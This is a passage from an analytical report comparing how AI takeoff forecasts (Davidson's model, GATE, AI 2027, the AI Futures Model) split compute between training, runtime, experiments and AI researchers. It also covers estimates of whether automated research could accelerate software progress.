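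Inside training, the developer pays once and every copy of the model benefits. Ord sees a wide range of possible outcomes. At the modest end, long reasoning could supply high-quality synthetic data and so revive the scaling of pre-training. At the other end is a form of self-improvement called iterated distillation and amplification:

1. A model thinks for a long time and produces better answers than it could give quickly.
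2. Training teaches the model to give those better answers quickly.
3. The improved model thinks for a long time again, starting from a higher level.

AlphaZero, the game-playing method in Jones's Hex experiment, works this way. Its tree search finds better moves than the network would choose alone, and the network then learns to choose those moves directly.

Suppose that 30 times as much thinking at runtime improves a model as much as ten times the training compute. If distillation preserved the whole benefit, three rounds of thinking and distillation would match a 1,000-fold increase in training compute, which is three of the four orders of magnitude in Davidson's central effective FLOP gap. Takeoff could then be much shorter than one would predict from the growth in chips.

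There are good reasons to expect less, because the gain from thinking longer has to persist through each round of training, and in games it shrinks as play improves. In the survey by Villalobos and Atkinson that Epoch AI reproduces, the range over which tree search can replace training falls suddenly toward zero as a model approaches perfect play. Mathematics has no apparent ceiling of this kind, and a proof checker can keep mistakes out of the training data. On open-ended tasks, training a model on its own output may reinforce its errors along with its insights. When models replace good medical answers with worse ones, as in the HealthBench results, training them on their final answers would reinforce that tendency.

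Spending figures cannot yet show which use is growing faster. OpenAI's serving share rose from about a quarter to a half, which suggests that deployment is. But rollouts, synthetic data and distillation are all counted as research and development, so the figures would not show a large increase in running models for those purposes.

### Two kinds of compute or one joint requirement?

One reason to keep counting training and runtime compute separately is that a developer can train a model once and copy it without limit. Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argue in a paper for Epoch AI that this gives AI increasing returns, meaning that doubling compute more than doubles output, because the developer can both train a model that needs less runtime compute and run more copies of it.

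The budget formula shows how strong the effect could be. If a is 1 and performance stays fixed, a developer with twice the budget can double its training compute, which halves the runtime compute each task needs. It also has twice as much runtime compute in total, so it can do four times as many tasks. A forecast that lumped all compute together would miss this effect because it would not separate the compute used once for training from the compute used for every task.

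Reasoning models do not remove that difference. Compute spent on rollouts and synthetic data still goes into a model that a developer can copy, so it can count as training. Compute spent on experiments can be a third category, because experiments make later models more efficient without adding to the compute of any one of them. Longer thinking can then be treated as a trade-off between training and runtime compute. Davidson's optional setting already does this, and within its cap it is equivalent to the logarithmic formula, with the exponent x equal to 1/a.

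Someone who favors a joint requirement would answer that this concedes the main point. Once training and runtime compute can be traded off, many combinations of the two are just enough to do a task, so the task has no single training requirement. Treating one combination as "the" requirement and the rest as adjustments hides a choice about how long the AI may think.

The objection is stronger because the curve probably has a different shape for different models. On hard mathematics problems, newer models kept improving at thinking budgets where older ones had stopped, whereas under the logarithmic formula ten times the thinking helps every model equally. If a rises as training improves, the share of compute used for running the model should grow with the total budget, from a third when a is 0.5 to two thirds when a is 2. A single exchange rate with a fixed cap cannot reproduce this. It would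 allow too much substitution for weak models and too little for strong ones.

Anyone setting a joint requirement for training and runtime compute also has to decide what counts as training compute, which raises the same accounting problems. Ord estimates that once developers have scaled up reinforcement learning, a FLOP of it adds much less ability than a FLOP of pre-training. A model distilled from a stronger one can be far more capable than its own training compute suggests. A full account would be a function of at least three inputs (pre-training, reinforcement learning and thinking time), with some allowance for what a model learned from other models. Few of the measurements needed to estimate such a function exist, whereas Davidson's thresholds require only a handful of guesses.

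The split with a trade-off is therefore more practical for forecasts of the whole economy, provided that the forecaster records computation by purpose and states the runtime budget behind each claim that AI can do a task. It is less adequate for AI research, because a developer may be willing to spend thousands of dollars of compute on a single idea that improves its next model, far more than an employer would pay for an ordinary hour of work. On the joint view, AI can then perform research tasks for that developer well before it can perform equally difficult tasks for anyone else using the same model.

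## How do later forecasting models divide compute?

Forecasters after Davidson kept the idea that training compute determines which tasks AI can do, but they differ in how they set the amount that goes to training. In Epoch AI's GATE model, an imaginary planner picks the best division for each simulated year. AI 2027, a scenario in which automated research produces superintelligence by the end of 2027, uses a table of shares that one forecaster chose by judgment. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, has since built a model with fixed shares, in which AI coders are of limited use without compute for experiments.

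### GATE: the best division for each year

*GATE* (2025) describes a simulation of the world economy that starts in 2025. Compute has two uses in it, training and running AI workers. Experiments do not appear as a third, because the only input to research on chips and algorithms in GATE is money. Each year's effective compute, C, splits into a part D for training and a part R for running AI workers:

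C = D + R

Training compute adds to a running total, T, as if the world had one continuous training run. Developers actually start over with new models, but Epoch AI argues that this matters little because training compute grows so fast that the most recent additions make up most of the total.

GATE allows runtime compute to replace training compute by default, whereas Davidson made this optional. It does so by raising T to an adjusted total, T*:

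T* = T × (largest useful increase in runtime compute)^(1/m)

The exponent m is the number of OOMs of runtime compute that replace one OOM of training compute. Its default value is 2, which matches the one of Davidson's two examples that needs more runtime compute. Runtime compute can usefully increase by at most five OOMs, so longer thinking can make up for a training total that is at most 2.5 OOMs, or about 300 times, too small.

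Epoch AI based both numbers on the survey by Villalobos and Atkinson. Four of the five OOMs are the midpoint of the survey's range across kinds of tasks. The fifth comes from overtraining, which means training a small model for longer than usual so that it takes little compute to run. GATE's basic runtime figures assume as much overtraining as possible, so a developer can save training compute by overtraining less.

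The adjusted total determines f, the share of tasks that AI can do. With default settings, the formula between 10³⁰·⁶ and 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP is:

f = 0.10 + 0.90 × (log₁₀ T* − 30.6) / 5.9

AI can do about 10 percent of tasks at the start. The share does not grow until T* reaches 10³⁰·⁶ FLOP, and each further OOM adds about 15 percent of tasks. Because T* is about 300 times T, the share starts to grow when the training total reaches about 10²⁸ FLOP, and AI can do every task at 10³⁴. With a training total of 10³² FLOP, AI can do 70 percent of tasks, but it could do only 32 percent without the allowance for longer thinking.

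GATE's requirement of 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP, which comes from Cotra's report, is probably stricter than Davidson's 10³⁶ by more than half an order of magnitude. Davidson's figure assumes 2020 algorithms, while GATE measures effective compute relative to 2025. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year in between, GATE's requirement is nearly three orders of magnitude higher.

### What an AI worker costs in GATE

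A task that AI can do only by thinking for a long time may still be too expensive to automate on a large scale. GATE numbers tasks from i = 0 for the easiest to i = 1 for the hardest. The runtime compute that one AI worker needs in a year is:

Runtime compute per worker = 10^(15 + 9i) × (Tᵢ / T)^m

Tᵢ is the training compute that task i requires without extra thinking. The second factor applies only while T is smaller than Tᵢ. The table shows the result for the hardest tasks if the compute used to run AI workers each year equals total training compute.

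| Training total (FLOP) | Extra runtime compute for thinking | Runtime compute per worker per year (FLOP) | AI workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁴ | 100,000-fold | 10²⁹ | 100,000 |
| 10³⁵ | 1,000-fold | 10²⁷ | 100 million |
| 10³⁶ | 10-fold | 10²⁵ | 100 billion |
| 10³⁶·⁵ | None | 10²⁴ | 3 trillion |

AI trained with 10³⁴ FLOP can do every task, but there are only enough chips to run 100,000 AI workers on the hardest ones, in a world with 3.6 billion human workers. The shortage ends quickly because each tenfold increase in training compute cuts the compute needed to run these workers by a factor of 100.

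Easy tasks need very little runtime compute in GATE. Epoch AI based the minimum on a 1990s neural network that recognized handwritten digits, and assumed that the network read about 20 characters a second. For the maximum, it added one or two OOMs to an estimate for the human brain. The range spans nine OOMs. For the task at the 20 percent mark, one AI worker needs about 2 × 10⁹ FLOP/s. Davidson's figure is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is still about 2,000 times higher than GATE's after adjusting for five years of software progress.

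In the early years, running AI workers takes little compute away from training. Epoch AI estimates that about 10²⁸ FLOP a year was available for running AI at the start of 2025. According to the formula, one percent of that could run over 12 billion workers on the hardest task AI could do at the time. Character recognition seems a poor guide to a tenth of all human work, and a more realistic minimum would make the planner's early choices harder.

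AI workers raise output by adding to human labor on each task AI can do. As in Davidson's model, a surplus of workers on some tasks cannot fully make up for a shortage on others. If AI supplies unlimited labor for half of all tasks and people move to the other half, the economy's combined labor input rises 5.8-fold with default settings, compared with at most eightfold in Davidson's model. Output rises only about threefold until investment provides more buildings and machines.

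### How the planner decides

Each year, the planner divides compute between training and running AI workers. It also divides the world's output between consumption and several kinds of investment, including chips and research. It aims to make people as well off as possible over about 160 years, with later consumption counting for less. The program starts from a guess about every year's decisions and improves all the decisions together in small steps.

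Running AI workers brings immediate benefits, while training brings later ones by letting AI do new tasks and by reducing the runtime compute it needs for tasks it can barely do. Doubling total training compute cuts the runtime compute needed for such a task to a quarter, so the same chips can run four times as many workers on it. Doubling the compute used to run workers would only double their number.

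Epoch AI published the year-by-year division as a chart without percentages, but its other results show how strongly the planner favors future gains. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that launched the model, reports that with default settings the planner immediately puts 20 percent of world output, or nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI development. Most of this spending comes long before AI produces much. Even with cautious assumptions about research, the modeled world has enough effective compute within two decades to automate most tasks. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that GATE's median parameters give a date of 2034 for artificial general intelligence.

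At the end of this path, training compute falls to zero in GATE, because once AI can do every task, a better model has no new tasks to learn. Epoch AI regards this as unrealistic, since training might still produce AI that can do valuable things no human can. In the model's equations, more training also remains useful for a while after AI can do every task, because it reduces the runtime compute that AI workers need for the hardest tasks until total training compute reaches 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP.

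Users cannot set the division directly, but they can change settings that affect the planner's choice. One option caps the size of training runs, as a regulator might. With a cap of 10³² FLOP, automation would stop at the 70 percent calculated above, and any further compute could only be used to run AI workers. Another option makes the planner doubt that full automation is possible, which reduces early investment. Epoch AI lists the training requirement, the FLOP gap and the returns to research as the most important parameters, but not the exchange rate between training and runtime compute.

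GATE's planner differs from an AI company in ways that affect how it divides compute. It knows from the start how much compute each task will take, and it doesn't need customers to pay for the next training run. OpenAI used about half of its compute for customers in 2025, partly because it needed the income. A company that needs such income would train less in the early years than the planner does.

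The planner may also be able to train on a scale that no real developer could. *GATE* cites an estimate by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond 10²⁸ to 10³¹ FLOP. Software in GATE can become at most 10,000 times as efficient as in 2025, so an effective total of 10³⁴ FLOP takes at least 10³⁰ physical FLOP. That is well within that range, although a total built up over many years would not have to come from one run. If the delays limit training, more of the compute would have to go into running AI workers.

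### AI 2027: shares chosen by judgment

The scenario in AI 2027's *Research* includes hundreds of thousands of AI research assistants inside the leading company and models trained with 1,000 times as much compute as GPT-4. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates how that company divides its compute. The table shows the percentages, including a small share for AI that monitors other AI.

| Use | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
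|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40 | 40 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Synthetic data | 20 | 20 | 20 | 27 | 22 |
| Experiments | 4 | 5 | 6 | 14 | 35 |
| Running AI researchers | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Outside customers | 33 | 30 | 28 | 20 | 13 |
| Monitoring | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Dean bases the 2024 column on OpenAI and describes this part of the forecast as a best guess. In the forecast, the company's total compute grows 60-fold between 2024 and late 2027. The shares for training and customers shrink, but training compute still grows 30-fold and compute for customers about 24-fold. Compute for experiments grows more than 500-fold.

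The share of compute that serves customers falls because the company delays releasing its best models and uses them for its own research. Training compute shifts from pre-training to later stages such as reinforcement learning. Pre-training falls from 60 percent of training compute in 2024 to 5 percent in late 2027, when the company is still improving a large model it pre-trained in 2026.

In the table, the share for AI researchers stays at only 6 percent throughout 2027, even as AI takes over research completely. Dean argues that a larger share would produce more research labor than the company could use, because the AIs would lack compute to test their ideas. By late 2027, 6 percent is equivalent to almost a million Nvidia H100 chips, which Dean estimates can run 600,000 copies of a model, each processing 430 tokens per second.

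The company also has to choose between more copies and faster ones. In Dean's example, 1,000 of the specialized chips expected in 2027 could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second or 1,000 copies at 1,350. Each copy in the second group is 30 times as fast, but the group produces about a fifteenth as many tokens in total. Davidson's count of AI workers doesn't show this choice, although the full report on that model gives AI researchers a one-time bonus for speed of thought.

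Dean does not include an exchange rate between training and runtime compute. But running models for longer can still improve later models, because a fifth or more of compute goes into synthetic data. Dean estimates that in 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o processed about 16 tokens for each token good enough to keep for training.

Changing the shares of compute would have little direct effect on the scenario's timeline. In Dean's table, the multiplier for how much AI speeds up research rises from 4 in early 2027 to 2,000 at the end of the year. Over the same period, the AI researchers' total token output rises less than fourfold and experiment compute a little over fivefold. Nearly all of the 500-fold increase in the multiplier must therefore come from the AIs becoming better researchers. The scenario ties each multiplier to a milestone such as "superhuman coder", so a company with somewhat more or fewer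 chips for AI researchers would still get roughly the same speedup.

The 2024 shares also conflict with later evidence. Dean puts training runs at 40 percent, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about 7 percent of its compute budget on final training runs and 67 percent on other research and development. If 20 percent went to synthetic data, as Dean assumes, 47 percent remains for experiments and other research. The categories do not match exactly, since Dean's training runs may include unsuccessful attempts that Epoch AI counts as research. But OpenAI may already have given experiments a larger share in 2024 than Dean expected the leading company to give them in late 2027.

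Such a company could not speed up its research much by moving compute from training to experiments, because it would already have done so. Its training runs would also be smaller than Dean projected. Dean expected a training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP to finish by February 2026. That is eight times the size of Grok 4's run, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known, though developers may have done larger runs without disclosing them. A lack of money does not seem to explain the difference, since OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, more than the $30 billion to $40 billion that Dean projected for the leading company.

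### The AI Futures Model: coders and experiments

The AI Futures Project's simulations of AI research treat compute very differently. *Pseudocode for the model*, a set of notes, describes an earlier simulation of takeoff that has no compute budget to divide. In this simulation, ten research teams choose from a pool of 10,000 possible experiments. Each experiment takes a certain time to design, program, run and analyze, and completing it improves the efficiency of AI algorithms by a certain amount. Better AI speeds up the design, programming and analysis but not the run itself, although better monitoring can shorten the run. No team can start a new experiment while three are running.

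In that simulation, experiments limit progress because they take time, and a user cannot test the effect of giving experiments more chips. The AI Futures Model, which the project released in December 2025, makes compute for experiments an explicit input. It allocates fixed percentages of the company's compute to training, experiments and AI coders.

Effective training compute determines how many coding tasks AI can do. For each task, coding labor is the work of people plus the work of AI:

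Coding labor on a task = human coders + efficiency × compute for AI coders

The efficiency is zero until effective compute reaches the level the task requires, and then rises as models improve. Extra runtime compute therefore cannot make up for a training run that is too small, as in Davidson's model with the trade-off turned off.

The AI Futures Project estimates the effective compute needed to fully automate coding from time horizons, a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If a system completes longer tasks because it reasons for longer, the AI Futures Model counts the improvement as an increase in effective training compute. This avoids an exchange rate between training and runtime compute, but it leaves out the extra chips that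 the reasoning uses.

The model combines coding labor with experiment compute to calculate experiment throughput, the rate at which the company can carry out useful experiments:

Throughput = [α × (experiment compute)^(0.65ρ) + (1 − α) × (coding labor)^(0.5ρ)]^(1/ρ)

The weight α sets the relative importance of the two inputs. The default value of ρ is −0.155, so each input is worth somewhat more when the other is plentiful. The exponents of 0.65 and 0.5 reduce the benefit of adding more of either input. With the exponent of 0.5, a hundred times as many coders working in parallel count as only ten times as much coding labor.

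If compute and labor start with equal weight, a hundredfold increase in coding labor raises throughput 2.9-fold, and a hundredfold increase in experiment compute raises it 3.8-fold. Both together raise it 14-fold. How much unlimited coding labor would speed up research is largely a guess, since the model's plausible range runs from 2-fold to about 200-fold.

Automating only part of coding helps much less because, in the model, different coding tasks are poor substitutes for each other. If AI provides unlimited labor on half of the tasks and people do the rest, total coding labor rises 2.8-fold. At equal weights, this speeds up experiments by only about 30 percent. Automating 90 percent of the tasks makes experiments 2.2 times as fast. Partly for this reason, the project's estimate for full automation of coding is three to five years later than its estimate for AI 2027. Its previous model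 gave 2027 or 2028 with median parameters, and the new one gives 2032.

Besides coding labor and experiments, the model includes research taste as an input to research. Taste is the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them, and the model multiplies throughput by it. Taste improves as effective compute grows, and the model assigns no separate compute to it. A better-trained AI therefore makes more research progress with the same experiments, without using extra chips.

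### What happens when the shares change

The AI Futures Model fixes the shares of compute that go to AI coders and experiments rather than optimizing them. Under its equation, the exact division seems to matter little over a wide range. Suppose AI does all the coding, the two inputs have equal weight, and the company starts with 10 percent of this compute on AI coders and 90 percent on experiments.

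| Share for AI coders (percent) | Share for experiments (percent) | Throughput relative to the starting division |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 80 | 1.14 |
| 40 | 60 | 1.22 |
| 60 | 40 | 1.16 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.95 |

Giving AI coders 20 to 60 percent of the compute produces nearly the same throughput. On these assumptions, AI 2027's split in late 2027, which gives experiments about six times as much compute as AI researchers, would be close to the second line. A higher weight on experiment compute would favor a smaller share for coders.

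The division between training and experiments affects timing more. Suppose a company uses the same amount of compute for each and buys enough chips to double one of them. Doubling training compute doubles effective compute at once. Doubling experiment compute raises throughput by about 25 percent when compute and labor have equal weight. If software efficiency was already tripling every year, the extra experiments would take about two and a half years to produce the same doubling of effective compute, and longer if new ideas became harder to find.

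A company that wanted the strongest model by a certain date would therefore run experiments first and switch to training near the end. Real developers can't plan this way because they need new models to sell in the meantime. Fixed shares are a reasonable simplification for a company with regular releases, but they could be badly wrong for one that expects AI to start improving itself soon.

The share of compute for AI coders matters less once AI has automated coding. The AI Futures Project expects further gains in coding to help less and less, because the supply of compute limits the number of experiments. The fastest takeoffs in its simulations occur when research taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, so that each doubling of AI capabilities takes less time than the one before. This happens with 38 percent of the parameter values that Eli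 Lifland, one of the model's developers, considers plausible.

In the published sensitivity results, the time between automated coding and superintelligence depends most on how quickly taste improves with effective compute, and less on how compute is divided. The parameter most closely related to the division of compute is how much a company would slow down with a tenth of its experiment compute. A pessimistic value for this parameter can extend the period to more than 6.5 years.

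The model gives a 43 percent chance of reaching superintelligence within three years of automated coding. Lifland raises this to 60 percent, partly because AI companies with plentiful labor could shift to research that needs less experiment compute, a possibility the model does not include.

The date of automated coding is even more sensitive to how the time-horizon trend continues. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) singles out a parameter that controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, and changing it alone could move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's simpler model has 8 parameters instead of 33, and its main forecast is that AI will do 99 percent of AI research and development in about 2032.

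New data changed the forecasts substantially within months. Daniel Kokotajlo, another member of the project, moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount. The update's reasons include a new version of METR's tests, results for newer models and a faster estimate of how quickly time horizons double. All of these concern what AI can do rather than changes in how companies divide their compute.

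### How the models compare

The models differ most on experiment compute. GATE leaves it out, while in the AI Futures Model it eventually becomes the main limit on research. The models also treat longer thinking differently, as the table shows.

| Model | Uses of compute | How the model sets the division | Can runtime compute replace training compute? | Effect of changing the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
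| Davidson (2023) | Largest training run; AI workers in software research, hardware research and the rest of the economy | Assumed shares that grow after "wake-up" until they reach a cap | Optional, up to a cap | Moving chips quickly into training can make takeoff very short |
| *GATE* (March 2025) | Training; AI workers | A planner chooses the best division each year | Yes, for up to 2.5 OOMs of training compute at the default rate | Users cannot set it directly; a cap on training can stop automation partway |
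| Dean, for AI 2027 (April 2025) | Training, synthetic data, experiments, AI researchers, customers, monitoring | Assumed shares that change from year to year | Only indirectly, by producing training data | Little direct effect, because the speedup depends on the AIs' research ability |
| AI Futures Project's earlier simulation | No compute budget; limits on the time and number of experiments | Does not apply | No | Does not apply |
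| AI Futures Project (December 2025) | Training, experiments, AI coders | Assumed fixed percentages | No; gains from longer thinking count as effective training compute | More training raises effective compute at once; more experiments speed up software progress |

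## Does running more AI systems as researchers speed up AI progress?

Once AI can do part of the work of AI research, a laboratory can use an hour of chip time to run an AI researcher, run an experiment or train the next model. Running more AI researchers usually speeds up progress at first. The size of the speedup depends on how many research tasks still need a person and how many experiments the researchers need to test their ideas.

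### What each chip-hour buys

Running AI researchers provides labor, such as writing code, proposing ideas or analyzing results, and the laboratory has to pay for each hour of it. Experiments provide evidence about whether an idea works. If the idea turns out to be a better algorithm, every later training run or AI worker may need less compute. Training produces a more capable model, which can take over more research tasks.

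*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labor, experiment compute, runtime compute and training compute as separate possible bottlenecks in AI research. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model gives experiment compute the role that machines and equipment play in the rest of the economy. No number of people or AI systems can do that part of the work.

A laboratory cannot use all its chips to run AI researchers, because a researcher who thinks of a better training method has to train some models with it to find out whether it works. A million AI researchers with no chips for experiments would mostly produce untested ideas. In the AI Futures Project's equation, with equal weights on labor and experiments, if AI coders' share of the compute they split with experiments rises from 10 to 99 percent, experiment throughput falls by about 70 percent, and at 100 percent it falls to zero.

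### More AI researchers or more capable ones?

Leaving experiments aside for now, in Davidson's simplified research equation, I = L^(1−f) × C^f, the value of extra AI researchers depends on f, the share of research tasks that AI has automated. Doubling the runtime compute C multiplies research input by 2^f, a gain of 19 percent when AI has automated a quarter of the tasks and 68 percent when it has automated three quarters.

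Now suppose that longer reasoning lets AI do half of the tasks instead of a quarter, but makes each AI worker ten times as expensive to run. If C is the number of AI workers the laboratory could run before the change, research input is:

Before: L^0.75 × C^0.25

After: L^0.5 × (C/10)^0.5

Dividing the second by the first gives (C/L)^0.25 / 10^0.5, which is greater than 1 only if C/L is greater than 100. Longer reasoning therefore raises research input only if the laboratory could previously run more than 100 AI workers for each human researcher.

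The simplified equation leaves out a constant that accounts for people and AIs each concentrating on fewer tasks as they divide the work. With the constant, research input is (C/f)^f × (L/(1−f))^(1−f). The constant rises from 1.75 when f is a quarter to 2 when f is a half, which slightly favors the change and lowers the threshold from 100 to about 60.

With Davidson's figure of 20,000 people working on AI software, a ratio of 100 AI workers per person means two million AI workers. If the chips available for research could run 100 million AI workers, or 5,000 per person, the simplified equation implies that switching to longer reasoning would raise research input 2.7-fold. If the chips could run only one million, switching would lower research input by 16 percent.

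The simplified equation overstates what large numbers of AI workers can do. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a formula in which they can only partly make up for scarce human work on other tasks:

I = [f^(1/σ) × C^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−f)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The parameter σ measures how easily work on one task can replace work on another. Tadepalli takes its value, 0.61, from GATE. When there are too few AI workers to cover all the tasks they can do, people also work on those tasks, and research input is L + C.

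The table applies both equations to the same example. Values below 1 mean that switching to longer reasoning slows research down.

| AI workers per human researcher before the switch | Change in research input, simplified equation | Change in research input, with bottlenecks between tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3-fold | 0.7-fold |
| 10 | 0.6-fold | 1.0-fold |
| 100 | 1.0-fold | 2.1-fold |
| 1,000 | 1.8-fold | 2.6-fold |
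| 10,000 | 3.2-fold | 2.8-fold |

With bottlenecks, the break-even point falls from 100 AI workers per human researcher to about 10. When people still have to do three quarters of the tasks, even unlimited AI labor can raise research input only 2.1-fold. Ten AI workers per person achieve nearly all of that gain, so cutting a much larger workforce by nine tenths reduces research input only slightly. Automating half of the tasks raises the limit to 5.9-fold.

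For the same reason, bottlenecks make extra copies of the same AI much less useful. With 100 AI workers per human researcher, doubling runtime compute raises research input by about 0.5 percent when AI has automated a quarter of the tasks and by 15 percent when it has automated three quarters. The simplified equation gives 19 and 68 percent for the same two cases.

In Davidson's central case, a 10,000-fold increase in training compute takes AI from 20 percent of tasks to all of them, an average of 20 percentage points per tenfold increase. At that rate, if AI can already do half of all research tasks, ten times the training compute would raise the share to about 70 percent. This would help more than running ten times as many AI workers once the laboratory has several hundred AI workers per human researcher in the simplified equation, or about five when bottlenecks are included. Ten times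 the training compute may require many more chips than ten times the AI workers, so a laboratory would also have to compare the costs.

### Can software progress accelerate without new chips?

Once AI can do all the research, the feedback between better software and more AI researchers could keep progress accelerating even without new chips. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson put the chance of this at about 65 percent. Davidson's median guess was that the acceleration would last for two to three orders of magnitude of software improvement. An improvement of 2.5 orders of magnitude would let the same chips do about 300 times as much cognitive work.

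Whether progress accelerates depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. Ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But there are also twice as many AI researchers to do it. The time each doubling takes therefore changes by a factor of:

2^(1/r) / 2

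With Davidson's estimate of 1.25 for r, each doubling takes 13 percent less time than the last, and the pace of progress doubles after five doublings. If ideas did not get harder to find, each doubling would take half as long as the last. Davidson concludes that the feedback by itself produces a gradual acceleration, and that a very sudden takeoff would more likely come from a fast transition to full automation.

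The table applies this formula to several estimates of the returns, most of which Tadepalli collected from earlier studies. The calculation assumes that AI does all the research, that researchers never duplicate each other's work and that experiments do not limit progress.

| Basis of the estimate | Returns, r | Time for each doubling relative to the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 115% |
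| Tadepalli's baseline | 1.07 | 96% |
| Computer vision | 1.2 to 1.26 | 89% to 87% |
| Davidson's 2023 estimate | 1.25 | 87% |
| Language models | 1.89 | 72% |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but nearly all of their uncertainty ranges include values below 1. The lower estimate for computer vision, for example, could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.6.

Later work at Forethought reached conclusions similar to Davidson's. In 2025, Eth and Davidson argued that AI able to automate all AI research could set off a "software intelligence explosion", and they put the returns between 1 and 4. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden estimated a 60 percent chance that, after such automation, more than three years of software progress would happen in one year. Their model holds experiment compute constant while cognitive labor grows, so the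 estimate depends on how well extra labor can make up for the lack of additional compute.

Both of these assume full automation from the start. Tadepalli asks instead whether progress could accelerate while AI is still taking over research tasks, with fixed chips and a fixed human staff. For that to happen, AI has to become both more efficient, so that the same chips supply more labor, and more capable, so that fewer tasks need a person. If AI only becomes more efficient, research is still held up by the tasks that people have to do. Greater capability without greater efficiency spreads the same AI workforce over more tasks, and research input can never exceed the total supply of human and AI labor.

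Each time cumulative research doubles, efficiency has to more than double, and so does the limit that the remaining human tasks place on research. In Tadepalli's baseline, efficiency rises 2.1-fold and the limit rises 11-fold. Efficiency barely meets this requirement, so it is the more likely obstacle.

The efficiency figure comes from comparing two trends. AI became about 2.5 times as efficient each year at a fixed level of performance, while research staff at leading companies grew about 2.4-fold. The capability figure comes from METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates from the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. But a laboratory's research may include more long projects than those tests do.

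Both conditions hold in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, but Tadepalli considers the data too poor to treat this as the probability of an explosion. In the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, none shows lasting acceleration, compared with 85 percent in the fifth with the fastest. The simulations leave out shortages of compute for experiments or training, which could only make lasting acceleration less likely.

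### How much does retraining slow things down?

A better training algorithm improves the AI researchers only after the laboratory has trained a new model with it, which can take months. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the delay in two ways.

If the pace of software research doubles after every five doublings of efficiency, the laboratory must also halve its training time for the whole cycle to become twice as fast. It can do this by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the compute. The pace then doubles after six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20 percent longer. In an extreme case where the pace would otherwise double after every doubling of efficiency, the extra doubling for training raises the number from one to two, which is a much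 larger slowdown.

The second method is a simple simulation that starts with AI that has just automated AI research and would double its efficiency in about a month. The table shows how long it takes for modeled progress to become infinitely fast. In reality, progress would reach some other limit first.

| Efficiency doublings needed to double the pace | Months without retraining | Months if the first training run took 30 days | Months if it took 100 days |
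|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

In the simulation, retraining makes the process take two to three and a half times as long, compared with 20 percent longer in the first calculation. The main reason is that the first calculation assumes developers have already shortened their training runs as research sped up, while the simulation assumes that automation arrives suddenly, when training runs are still long.

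The slowdown in the simulation comes partly from waiting for new models to train and partly from having less compute for research. Retraining takes half of the compute, all of which would otherwise go to finding better algorithms. Halving the research effort would double the time even if training were instantaneous.

A laboratory can adopt better prompts, better tools or more efficient ways of running its AI researchers right away, without training a new model. The simulation with retraining leaves out these improvements, which makes its results somewhat pessimistic. The need for training data could also slow progress. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that once AI surpasses people, it will have to produce its own high-quality training data, because human experts can no longer supply it. This would slow the acceleration but need not stop it, since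 reinforcement learning can already produce better data than people write.

### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

None of these estimates of acceleration shows whether a growing AI workforce can keep making progress if experiment compute stays fixed. Optimists point out that researchers with more time can choose experiments more carefully, design them better and learn more from small ones. Skeptics reply that researchers eventually have to test ideas at large scale, since a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

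The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1 for labor and experiment compute, extra labor can keep making up for a shortage of compute. If it is below 1, the two are complements, and extra labor eventually adds almost nothing unless compute grows too.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages during this period. If companies responded by using much more compute per employee, that would suggest compute can readily replace labor. Whitfill and Wu compared the two trends and found an elasticity of 2.58, well above 1.

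They then tried a second version, which measures research compute by the number of experiments it could run at nearly the scale of the company's largest models. Chips became cheaper, but the largest models grew so fast that each of these experiments became more expensive relative to wages. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

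The two results imply different conditions for software progress to accelerate on fixed chips. If the elasticity is above 1, progress can accelerate as long as the returns to research are high enough. If it is below 1, progress accelerates only if new ideas get easier to find as software improves. But if ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

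An elasticity of exactly 1 is between these cases, because then only labor's share of the returns counts. If labor and experiments matter equally, r has to exceed 2, rather than 1, for progress to accelerate. None of the central estimates in the table of returns is that high.

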